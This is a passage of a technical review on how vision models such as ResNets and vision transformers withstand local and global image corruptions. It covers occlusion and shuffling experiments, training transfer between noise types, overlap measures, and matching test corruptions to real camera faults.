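| 196 (100%) | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

ResNet50 made 2.5 times as many errors as DeiT-small when half the patches were corrupted, but only 1.3 times as many when all of them were. A test that corrupted only whole images would have missed most of DeiT-small's advantage, which depends on having some clean patches. Corrupting the last 36 patches raised ResNet50's error rate by 6 percentage points and DeiT-small's by 17.

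ResNet50 did far better here than in the blackout test at the same coverage. Many corruptions leave some content in the damaged patches and add less abrupt edges than black squares do. The networks were also trained differently, so the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed. A tester can separate the effects of missing and misleading content by filling the same masks with black, the image's average colour and strong noise. If the noise is strong enough, all three hide the same content, so differences in accuracy must come from what the filling adds.

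Researchers have since used the blackout test to compare training methods. *TransMix* (2021) blacks out random, object and background patches in separate tests, and *MixPro* (2023) uses the same three settings. *MixPro* reports that its version of DeiT-S did better than both the *TransMix* version and the original at every level of occlusion.

### Shuffled detail and shuffled layout

Moving pixels instead of hiding them preserves the picture's colours but destroys either its fine detail or its overall layout. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) compared people and networks on such images in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*. They call a change "local" if it disrupts detail and "global" if it disrupts the object's overall shape, regardless of how much of the image it affects. For example, rearranging large blocks is "global" even though each block stays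 intact.

They used 320 × 320 photographs in ten classes and trained a separate copy of each network for every type and setting of the shuffle. ResNet50 had 86.2% accuracy without any shuffling. Its accuracy with shuffling depended on the width of the blocks:

| Change | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 80 pixels | 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks moved, contents intact | 85.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
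| Pixels shuffled inside each block | 79.1% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 53.9% |
| Both | 68.2% | 66.2% | 58.1% | 51.4% |

Rearranging blocks made almost no difference to accuracy, so ResNet50, after training on such pictures, could recognise objects from pieces without their layout. Shuffling the pixels inside blocks lowered accuracy more as the blocks grew, because the pixels could move farther. With pixels shuffled across the whole image, ResNet50 still had 47.5% accuracy, almost five times better than guessing. If each image was shuffled differently at random, the network could only have used its mix of colours.

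People and networks had difficulty with different changes. People made no errors when blocks of at least 80 pixels changed places, or when half the pixels moved at random across the image. But they did much worse than the networks when every pixel moved within its block, and could only guess when every pixel was shuffled across the whole image. When half the pixels moved within regions that followed the picture's outlines, people were nearly perfect, while ResNet50's accuracy was 71% to 76%. The researchers conclude that people rely on contours and networks on colour and texture.

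The comparison is uneven because the networks trained on thousands of shuffled images, while the people practised on 11 pictures. The training also makes ResNet50 look much more robust than it is in ordinary use. It kept 83.9% accuracy with half the pixels likely to move, whereas in Swingler's experiment, random swaps affecting 9% of the pixels halved the accuracy of a ResNet50 that hadn't been trained on them. The researchers recruited 32 people and excluded two, but everyone saw the same three pictures for each setting, so one unusually easy picture could change a human result considerably.

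VOneResNet50, a network with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, had only 4% to 5% accuracy in most tests that shuffled pixels within or between outlined regions. Guessing among ten classes should give about 10%, so these low scores are more likely due to an error in training or scoring than to a special weakness to shuffling.

*Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022) introduced five of these changes in an earlier study of small CIFAR-100 photographs, where people mostly did better than networks. With the larger photographs, whether people or networks did better depended on the type of shuffle, so neither study supports a single ranking of the two.

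### Where the damage falls

A patch in the centre of a photograph usually does more harm than one in a corner, for two reasons. Photographers tend to put the main object in the centre, so a patch there hides more evidence. In a convolutional network, a central pixel also affects more features. If each feature depends on pixels up to h positions away in every direction, a pixel in the middle affects (2h + 1)² features, while a pixel in the corner affects only (h + 1)². For h = 20, that is 1,681 features compared with 441.

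Gu and colleagues separated these two causes by placing adversarial patches at every position. ResNet18 was most vulnerable near the centre, while DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable everywhere. They then chose photographs with the main object in a corner, and patches in the centre still fooled the ResNet more often. For DeiT, patch position made little difference even when the object was in the centre. These patches work by misleading the model, so the experiment isolates the effect of the architecture. An ordinary corruption that covers the object also removes evidence, which a transformer can't avoid losing.

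In segmentation, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues likewise found that transformers were less sensitive to the position of an adversarial patch. But moving the patch from the centre to a corner also made little difference to two of the convolutional models, reducing the relative loss of accuracy by only about 0.05 for BiSeNet-ResNet101 and 0.06 for PSPNet. This is probably because both models also combine information from distant parts of the image.

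*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* includes a position test without adversarial patches. The researchers shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and put it in one corner of a black 224 × 224 image. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% accuracy and ResNet50 5.4%. The choice of corner hardly changed either model's accuracy, with ResNet50's ranging only from 4.9% to 5.7%. The test has no version with the small photograph in the centre, so it can't show whether ResNet50 failed because of the position, the smaller object or the black area, which fills 67% of the image. The length of the black border can't explain all of ResNet50's failures, because the border between picture and background was only 256 pixels long here, far shorter than the borders at which small black boxes halved its accuracy.

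Averaging accuracy over random patch positions can hide a serious weakness. If a patch lowers accuracy by 40 points in one of 16 positions and has no effect in the others, the average falls by only 2.5 points. A tester can instead measure accuracy with the patch at each position in a 4 × 4 grid, which takes 16,000 classifications for 1,000 images. If the tester also records how much of the object the patch hides each time, they can compare positions where it hides the same amount.

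### Detecting partial damage

Partial damage can be easier to detect than damage to the whole image, because the clean areas provide a reference. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, used this in a four-legged robot that finds its footing with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the scene at every pixel. The robot's network divides the depth image into 24 cells and learns to predict the same summary of the whole scene from each one. A cell ℓ gets the disagreement score

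s_ℓ = ‖û_ℓ − median of the other 23 predictions‖

where û_ℓ is the cell's own prediction. The researchers set a threshold for each cell that 99% of clean frames stay below, so a clean frame has about 0.24 flagged cells on average. The robot normally ignores flagged cells. Setting the thresholds requires no examples of corruption.

To measure detection, the researchers used the number of flagged cells to tell corrupted frames from clean ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random corrupted frame has more flagged cells than a random clean one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing. They also measured how often a simulated robot completed its course with the check switched off and on:

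| Corruption | What it changes | AUROC | Success, check off | Success, check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging vine | A strip 8 pixels wide | 0.95 | 39.0% | 65.7% |
| Dropout | 20% of pixels, in smooth patches | 0.94 | 40.0% | 47.6% |
| Flying pixels | 10% of pixels, scattered | 0.73 | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Gaussian noise | Every pixel | 0.51 | 93.8% | 93.0% |

How concentrated the damage is seems to matter more than how much of the image it covers. Dropout and flying pixels are both local, but scattering wrong values over 10% of an 87 × 58 image puts about 21 in each cell's area. All the predictions can then shift together, shifting the median too. When damage affects no more than 11 cells, most of the predictions used for each median are unaffected.

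The strength of the corruptions could also explain part of the difference. The two that were hardest to detect also did the least harm, so they may have disturbed the network's features too little to cause disagreement. Testing the noise at a strength that makes the robot fail as often as the vine does would show whether this is the reason. Detecting a corruption also didn't guarantee that the robot could recover from it. The check recognised dropout almost as well as the vine, but it raised the success rate by only 8 points with dropout, compared with 27 with the vine, perhaps because dropout left too little useful depth information.

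A check based on the whole image has the opposite weakness, since averaging dilutes local damage. Wu's full detector calculates seven statistics from its colour and infrared features, including how well the two agree, and uses them to choose how to process the picture. The table compares it with a version of nearly the same size that chooses from image content alone. Each pair gives the share of the clean score that the content-only version kept, followed by the share that the full version kept:

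| Corruption | 25% of image | 50% of image | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 97.4%, 98.2% | 95.7%, 97.0% | 93.9%, 96.0% |
| Noise in the colour image | 97.7%, 98.5% | 96.1%, 97.3% | 92.2%, 95.4% |
| Missing infrared | 96.4%, 97.5% | 91.8%, 94.2% | 84.2%, 90.9% |

The benefit of the statistics falls from 6.7 points when the whole infrared image is missing to 1.1 points when a quarter is. Wu attributes the smaller benefit to averaging, but a smaller corruption also causes less loss for the statistics to prevent. They prevented 42% of the content-only version's loss when all the infrared was missing and 31% when a quarter was. For blur, they prevented 34% and 31%. Averaging therefore explains only part of the decline for missing infrared and almost none of it for blur.

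## Whether training against one kind protects against the other

Training experiments can show whether two corruptions expose the same weakness. A researcher trains a network on images with corruption A and tests it on images with corruption B. If accuracy on B rises almost as much as it would after training on B itself, the two probably expose the same weakness. If accuracy doesn't rise, they probably expose different ones, but this evidence is weaker because the network may have learned a narrow way to handle A, such as ignoring pure white pixels, without fixing a weakness that both corruptions expose.

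### Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure of transfer in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They first compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of altered image. ImageNet's thousand labels include over a hundred dog breeds, so they grouped some labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle. A network's answer was the category whose labels had the highest total probability. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Most experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in all.

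People and networks did about equally well on grey pictures and on pictures with reversed colours. People were slightly better with low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and uniform noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount between −w and w to every pixel. With w = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, people were still right about 75% of the time.

The networks also made a different kind of error. As images got worse, people continued to use all 16 categories about equally, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the answers:

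H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in category k. The result is 4 bits if a network uses all 16 categories equally and 0 if it always gives the same answer. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image. A network that always answers "bottle" has an overall accuracy of 6.25%, which is chance level, but it labels every bottle correctly, so testing it only on bottles would not reveal the effect of the noise.

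Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several image types. These networks beat people on the corruption they had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, a local corruption, performed at chance on uniform noise, a global one. The network trained on uniform noise also performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Even networks trained on eight image types, including one of the two noises but not the other, had 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

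The researchers had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. Shen and colleagues' later human results for impulse and uniform noise support this.

### What differed besides coverage

This failure seems to show that protection doesn't carry over between local and global corruptions, but the difference in how much of the picture they cover may not be the cause. Differences in colour or contrast don't explain the failure, because the paper's supplement shows that the researchers turned both the salt-and-pepper and the uniform-noise pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the noise.

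However, the shared preparation may have made salt-and-pepper noise unusually easy to recognise. Cutting the contrast turns a pixel value v into 0.3v + 0.35, so every clean pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and any black or white pixel must be noise. A network could learn to ignore those pixels and rely on the grey ones. That wouldn't help with uniform noise, which leaves no clean pixels and, for w up to 0.35, never turns a pixel black or white. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it accounts less well for why training on uniform noise failed to protect against salt-and-pepper noise. At the strongest setting of uniform noise, clipping turns 44% of the pixels black or white, so that network's training images included many such pixels.

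The salt-and-pepper noise was also less local than its name suggests. Its eight settings changed between 0% and 95% of the pixels, and training used them equally often, so the noise changed about 44% of the pixels on average. A difference in strength is unlikely to explain the failure. For a mid-grey pixel, uniform noise with w = 0.35 has the same squared error as salt-and-pepper noise on about a sixth of the pixels, and both training sets included weaker and stronger noise.

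Other experiments have found strong transfer between local and global noise. For example, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 improved as much on impulse noise as on Gaussian noise. Their training and test images had full colour and contrast, and their impulse noise was much sparser than the noise in the salt-and-pepper experiment. Repeating that experiment at full contrast would show whether the image preparation caused the failure.

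### A blank patch, a noisy patch and noise everywhere

Researchers can compare the effects of extent and mechanism using three training methods. Cutout fills a randomly placed square with the average colour of the training images. Gaussian training adds noise to the whole picture. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. Patch Gaussian is therefore local like Cutout and uses noise like Gaussian training.

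The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last four columns show errors relative to the ordinary network, so 0.60 means 40% fewer errors. These columns cover 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions, applied without the extra JPEG compression.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All 12 | Impulse noise (local) | Gaussian noise (global) | Fog (global) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
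| Cutout | 76.2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Gaussian | 75.6% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Cutout and impulse noise are both local, but training on Cutout did not improve accuracy on impulse noise. Training on noise over the whole image reduced errors on impulse noise by 38%, and training on noise inside a patch reduced errors on whole-image Gaussian noise by 41%. In these tests, protection depended on whether the training corruption was noise, regardless of how much of the image it covered.

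The noisy patches varied in width up to 250 pixels on a 224-pixel image and could extend past the border, so they covered about 26% of the picture on average. The noise inside them had a standard deviation of up to 1.0, compared with 0.1 for whole-image noise. Before clipping, Patch Gaussian therefore added about 26 times as much squared error as whole-image noise. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most robustness to noise while keeping accuracy on clean images above a limit where possible. Leaving part of each picture clean may have allowed them to use stronger noise. Patch Gaussian's small lead over whole-image noise could come from this extra strength rather than from the patch itself.

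Results were similar for an object detector. With ordinary training, it scored 33.2 on clean COCO photographs and 11.6 on photographs with Gaussian noise over the whole image. Training with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to only part of the picture, raised the noisy score to 26.1, the same as with whole-image noise training. Patch Gaussian also raised the clean score to 34.2, while whole-image noise training lowered it to 29.3.

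On CIFAR-10, one network trained with Cutout using 12-pixel squares had an average error on corrupted images 26% higher than with ordinary training. With 16-pixel squares, its error was the same as with ordinary training. Such a large difference between similar settings suggests that results may vary considerably between training runs.

The measured protection also depends on file format. Training on global noise reduced ResNet-50's errors on impulse noise by 38% on uncompressed images, but by only about 5% on ImageNet-C's released JPEG files. A tester using only the released files could wrongly conclude that training on global noise barely protects against local noise.

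### Random changes of different norms

Siedel and colleagues found a much sharper divide between sparse and dense noise. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with random image changes of one norm at a time. The L0 changes resemble sparse salt-and-pepper noise, the L2 changes resemble faint Gaussian noise, and the L∞ changes resemble faint uniform noise.

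Training on L0 corruptions protected strongly against L0 but less against the other norms, and training on the other norms did not protect effectively against L0. Training on L2 and L∞ protected against both of those norms. L0.5 corruptions also change every value, but they change a few much more than the rest. Networks trained on L0.5 did better on L∞ than networks trained on L∞ did.

The researchers explain the divide by checking which random changes fall in the same region of the space of possible images. L0 and L2 changes almost never fall within each other's typical range, while changes of similar norms above zero often overlap. An L0 change alters few values and alters each as much as possible, so this explanation doesn't separate the effect of how many values change from the effect of how much each changes. A researcher could separate the two by changing 5% of the values by a small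 amount and seeing which kind of training helps.

These results seem to conflict with the 38% reduction in impulse-noise errors after Gaussian training, though part of the conflict may come from the measure. Siedel and colleagues express each network's accuracy as a share of the best network's on the same corruption, and the best networks on L0 had trained on it. A network could therefore make far fewer errors than an ordinary one and still score low. The studies also used different image sizes and training strengths.

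Combining the norms worked better than training on any one of them. The table gives error rates for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean images | Average over nine norms | Common corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| L0 | 23.6% | 47.3% | 44.8% |
| L2 | 29.0% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| L∞ | 28.9% | 37.4% | 47.0% |
| L0, L2 and L∞ mixed | 26.0% | 28.4% | 41.8% |

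Only one of the nine norms is L0, so the middle column favours training on the other norms. The mixture also included stronger corruptions than the single-norm training, which may explain part of its lead. The mixture's low error on corruptions such as blur and fog is harder to explain by overlap with the training noise. Training on L2 or L∞ alone slightly raised the error on those corruptions, while the mixture lowered it by more than four points.

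### Measuring overlap between corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned transfer into a number. They train one network on corruption A, one on B and one on clean images only. If R is a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy, the overlap is

O = ½ · [(R_B(trained on A) − R_B(clean)) / (R_B(trained on B) − R_B(clean)) + (R_A(trained on B) − R_A(clean)) / (R_A(trained on A) − R_A(clean))]

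Negative results count as 0, and two identical corruptions score 1. Suppose training on B raises R_B from 0.5 to 0.9, while training on A raises it only to 0.6. The first ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the second ratio is 0.5, the overlap is 0.375. A score of 0.5 can mean moderate transfer in both directions or full transfer in one and none in the other, so it's best to report both ratios. The score is also unreliable when training on a corruption barely helps with that corruption, because the denominator is then close to zero.

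On 100 ImageNet classes, ImageNet-C's three noises overlapped strongly, so impulse noise belonged with the two global noises. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped significantly.

Two other local corruptions had no overlap with any of the 15. One, called "border", covers the edges of the picture with a single shade to a depth of 10 to 45 pixels, which is 17% to 64% of a 224-pixel image. The other, "obstruction", covers a randomly placed square with a single shade, hiding 5% to 29%. Laugros and colleagues tested both on networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. The table gives their errors relative to AlexNet's, as in mCE:

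| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Rest of ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images (repainted in other styles) | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT (noise learned to be difficult) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by another network) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

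All four methods helped with ImageNet-C, but three made the networks worse at handling hidden regions. The two with the largest gains on noise and blur did worst on border and obstruction. This is the clearest evidence that protection against mostly global corruptions can fail to carry over to local ones. The finding applies to solid hidden regions but doesn't extend to every local corruption, because impulse noise, which is also local, overlapped with the global noises.

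In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, then applied the method to 40 corruptions and grouped those that had similar patterns of overlap with the rest. Five of the six groups had a clear visual meaning: movement or warping, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. The sixth was mixed. To check the groups, they compared the accuracy losses of 21 other models. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a group and 0.10 between groups. Although the method used no information about appearance or coverage, most of its groups correspond to what a corruption does to the picture rather than how much of it changes.

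### How MNIST-C avoided redundant corruptions

Mu and Gilmer (2019) used training experiments to select corruptions that make networks fail in different ways for MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. They trained networks on various combinations of 31 candidate corruptions and kept 15, avoiding groups on which the networks performed very similarly. They also required each corruption to be realistic, to lower accuracy and to leave the digit readable.

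In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on 30 of 31 corruptions and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy on the 15 selected corruptions rose only from 90.7% to 92.2%. This gain came entirely from shifted digits, on which accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4%. On the other 14, average accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

The local corruptions had very different results:

| Corruption left out of training | What it changes | Trained on clean digits | Trained on the other 30 |
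|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | Draws a bright zigzag over the digit | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Dotted line | Draws a dotted line | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Spatter | Covers small regions with splotches | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Stripe | Inverts the values in a vertical stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% |

The improvement on zigzags is easy to understand, because the training set still included two other kinds of line. The result for stripes is more surprising. The 30 training corruptions included inverting the whole image, and the network learned to read inverted digits, but this didn't protect it when only a stripe was inverted, and its accuracy fell. It may have used overall brightness to decide whether a picture was inverted, and a stripe would make that cue misleading. The other 29 corruptions could also have caused the drop, so a direct test would train on whole-image inversion alone.

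### Similarity as a better predictor than coverage

Coverage may matter less than how closely a test corruption resembles something in the training set. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance with a trained network. For any image change t, they average the resulting change in the network's final features over many images, which gives a vector f(t). The distance from a training method to a test corruption c is then

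d = minₐ ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where a runs over sampled training changes and f̄(c) is the average over draws of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training example, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

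In one study, researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training changes to the corruption was above 0.6. Training on images shifted sideways, for example, helped with motion blur because blending shifted copies of an image looks like blur. The distance didn't predict errors on brightness.

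ImageNet-C̄ tests whether robust training works on unfamiliar corruptions, using the ten of 30 new corruptions least similar to those in ImageNet-C. A network trained with Patch Gaussian had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set, while an ordinary network's error hardly changed (58.1% and 57.7%). Patch Gaussian's advantage therefore shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, and most of what remained came from a single noise corruption. Five models that didn't rely mainly on altered training images did not do consistently worse on the new set, so it isn't simply harder.

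One of the new corruptions, a checkerboard, hides parts of the picture. The three training methods that had done worse on border and obstruction also did worse here, with errors of 52.8% to 56.9% compared with 49.4% for the ordinary network. AugMix again did better than the ordinary network, at 46.1%. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image changes, did best at 43.8%. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps because some of its changes leave empty areas. ANT and DeepAugment had different training settings from the others, so small differences may have other causes. But the two studies agree, which makes it more likely that these methods weaken networks against hidden regions.

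Similarity between the training and test corruptions explains why training on whole-image Gaussian noise protects against impulse noise while Cutout doesn't. It explains the failed transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise only if similarity is measured in the network's features, because the two noises look alike to people. Spatial frequency explains that failure even less well. Both noises have roughly equal energy at every frequency, so a network that had learned to ignore fine detail should have improved on both. Frequency better explains why noise training can reduce accuracy on fog.

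Mintun and colleagues' distance also has an unfair advantage over coverage. It is calculated with a trained network of the same design as those under test, so it reflects how such networks respond to each corruption, whereas coverage uses only the pixels. Calculating the distance with another network gave similar results, however. A fair comparison would calculate both measures for the same pairs of training and test corruptions, including many with hidden regions, and check which better predicts the gain.

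### Results from 2025 and 2026

The older experiments mostly used ResNets and other convolutional networks. Newer studies generally confirm that training against one kind of corruption protects unevenly against others, but none settles how this depends on how much of the image a corruption covers.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether protection transfers between corruptions without training directly on corrupted images. They measured how a corruption changes the activity in one layer of a small convolutional network, added random noise with the same pattern to that layer, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures of clothing. The corruptions tested included a black square in a random position. Noise based on motion blur raised accuracy on strong motion blur from 30% to 64%. For most corruptions, noise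 based on a different corruption gave little or no benefit. Transfer worked best between Gaussian and impulse noise. They report similar results for a vision transformer.

Results are more favourable for *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a method for repairing trained networks. It retrains a network on one corruption at a time so that the network responds to the same parts of the clean and corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, robustness to a second corruption stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 pairs. It fell in the other 72, about a third, although Zhang, Wang and Zhao conclude that such repairs rarely harm robustness to other corruptions. Only the 28 pairs that include impulse noise combine a local corruption with a global one. AR2's overall scores also can't be compared directly with AugMix's, because AR2 retrains a separate network on each corruption.

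Some newer methods do help with corruptions left out of training. *DARA* (2026), a method for recognising individual animals in photographs, outperformed ordinary training and AugMix on unseen corruptions in all four of its datasets. This is weaker evidence of transfer between different failure modes if the unseen corruptions closely resembled the training ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) had already reported in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that training on carefully chosen corruptions can help with unseen ones.

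*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) also supports the finding that a few examples are enough. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained most of their protection against salt-and-pepper noise when the share of noisy training images rose from 0% to 10%. Larger shares added little protection and generally reduced accuracy on clean images. Developers can therefore add a small number of locally corrupted images to a training set of mostly globally corrupted ones without losing much clean accuracy.

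In 2023, Siedel and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network averaged 89.4% accuracy (10.6% error) on common corruptions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C by training on computer-generated images and repainting some of them in other styles. Since nearly all of that benchmark's corruptions are global, the higher score doesn't show whether the network is also more accurate when part of an image is hidden.

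### A training test that separates extent from mechanism

Three training corruptions would be enough for a direct test: Gaussian noise over the whole image, Gaussian noise inside one square, and a square of flat grey. The two noises should have the same average squared error after clipping, and the two squares should have the same sizes and positions. The researcher would train one network on each corruption and one on clean images, then test all four networks on all three corruptions.

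The noisy square should overlap most with the grey square if extent matters more, and with the whole-image noise if mechanism matters more. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues' results favour mechanism, but they didn't test their networks on images with a square hidden. The noise inside the square should be weak enough to leave some of the image visible, because otherwise it would remove as much content as the grey square does. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would show whether a difference in overlap is larger than the variation between runs.

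## Choosing corruptions that match the system to be deployed

Protecting a model against one corruption may not protect it against another, so a test should include the faults that the system is likely to encounter. Testers can list what can go wrong with each part of the camera and choose a corruption for each fault.

### From faults to corruptions

Engineers call this kind of listing a failure mode and effects analysis. They list each part's possible failures with their causes and effects, rank them by risk, and deal with the worst first. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did this for a car's front camera, which they divided into the lens, the body, the colour filter, the sensor and the processor that produces the finished picture. They had no data for credible risk ratings, so they simulated the failures in 130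 configurations and ran six object detectors on the resulting images. A company with repair logs can add how often each fault occurs.

Their list separates faults that alter the image from faults that leave no image. Condensation can be either kind, depending on whether it forms on the lens or inside the camera body. The system still has to detect a missing image and respond safely, even though a missing image isn't a corruption.

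A damaged image can also hurt a detector's performance more than a missing one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance, and all of them did worse with dirty lenses than with missing cameras. The two tests may not have affected the same number of cameras, so anyone testing a robot should repeat the comparison with the same cameras dirty and then switched off.

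Most common faults fit one of the four combinations:

| Fault | Kind | Corruption to use |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus, compression | Global, deterministic | Blur, or JPEG at the system's own settings |
| Low light | Global, deterministic, but usually with random noise | Darken the image, then add noise |
| Sensor noise | Global, stochastic | New noise in every frame |
| Raindrops, dirt, glare | Local, stochastic | A new mask for each scene or journey |
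| Dead pixels, scratches | Local, deterministic | One saved mask for each camera |

How to simulate a scratch depends on whether the tester is testing one camera or a fleet, because a scratch is fixed for one camera but varies across a fleet. To test a fleet, the tester can generate a different scratch for each simulated camera and apply it to all of that camera's images. Dirt is similar, because it usually stays in place for a whole journey.

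A dead pixel is usually larger in the finished picture than on the sensor. Each point on the sensor records only red, green or blue, and the processor estimates the two missing colours from nearby points. If it averages the nearest values, a dead red point changes the red value of its own pixel and its eight neighbours. A test that blackens one pixel in all three colours therefore simulates a fault of the wrong size and colour.

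Some faults start as local corruptions and become global. Condensation, for example, may begin as a patch at the edge of the lens and spread until it covers the whole view. *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2024) distinguishes such gradual failures from sudden ones, such as an object cracking the lens. A tester can imitate a slowly fogging lens with nested masks based on a smooth random pattern, so that the fog spreads in patches instead of scattered pixels. Once the fog covers the whole image, any further severity levels have to increase its strength.

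For video, the tester must also decide what persists between frames. Oei and colleagues make frost change smoothly over time, with different patterns on the left and right cameras. They generate new noise for every frame, and their raindrops and snowflakes follow paths through the three-dimensional scene.

Faults can also occur together, and Becker and colleagues warn that applying them in a different order can change the resulting image considerably. The natural order follows the light through weather, lens and sensor, then continues with processing and compression. For example, blurring or resizing an image weakens any noise already in it, but noise added after the blur keeps its full strength.

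### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real ones

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic and real-world corruptions using models trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene. They tested the models on Cityscapes validation images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages over the classes.

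The researchers then calculated how closely the models' synthetic and real scores were correlated:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. A correlation of 0.76 means the synthetic average accounts for 58% of the variation in the real scores, which is enough to help choose models for further testing. The correlation doesn't predict how many errors a model will make, because it would be perfect even if every model scored exactly 30 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow. Some models are also better at the task in any conditions, which raises both their synthetic and real scores. Correlating the models' drops from their clean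 scores would show how much of the agreement is due to robustness.

The weak result for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Its simulated fog also doesn't vary with distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects most. Oei and colleagues instead calculate fog from the scene's estimated depth.

The study doesn't separate local from global corruptions. Impulse noise is the only local corruption among the 15, and ACDC has no real counterpart for it. ACDC also includes rain, which is missing from ImageNet-C.

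A project page titled *real word corruptions* lists sixteen faults based on damage to real cameras, such as a blocked lens, a broken focus motor and faulty white balance. The researchers simulated each fault at several levels and tested twelve object detectors on everyday photographs and driving scenes. Faults that changed colours were especially harmful, and some detectors with high accuracy on clean images were still vulnerable. Because the faults were simulated, the study can't show whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones. It also groups the faults by damaged part, so a blocked lens (local) and fog (global) both count as "camera damage".

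Regrouping the results as local and global wouldn't be enough, because corruptions at the same level differ in strength. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, a blocked lens produces about six times the squared error of faulty bad-pixel correction at level 1, but less than a quarter as much at level 5. The blocked lens's squared error barely changes across the five levels, so a detector whose performance drops by about the same amount at every level isn't necessarily robust to worsening damage.

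There is less evidence for local faults. *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* compared simulated broken lenses with real images from the internet. The two sets differed statistically, but the simulated cracks could cause the same problems for a detector. This supports using simulated cracks to find failures, but not to estimate how often failures will happen.

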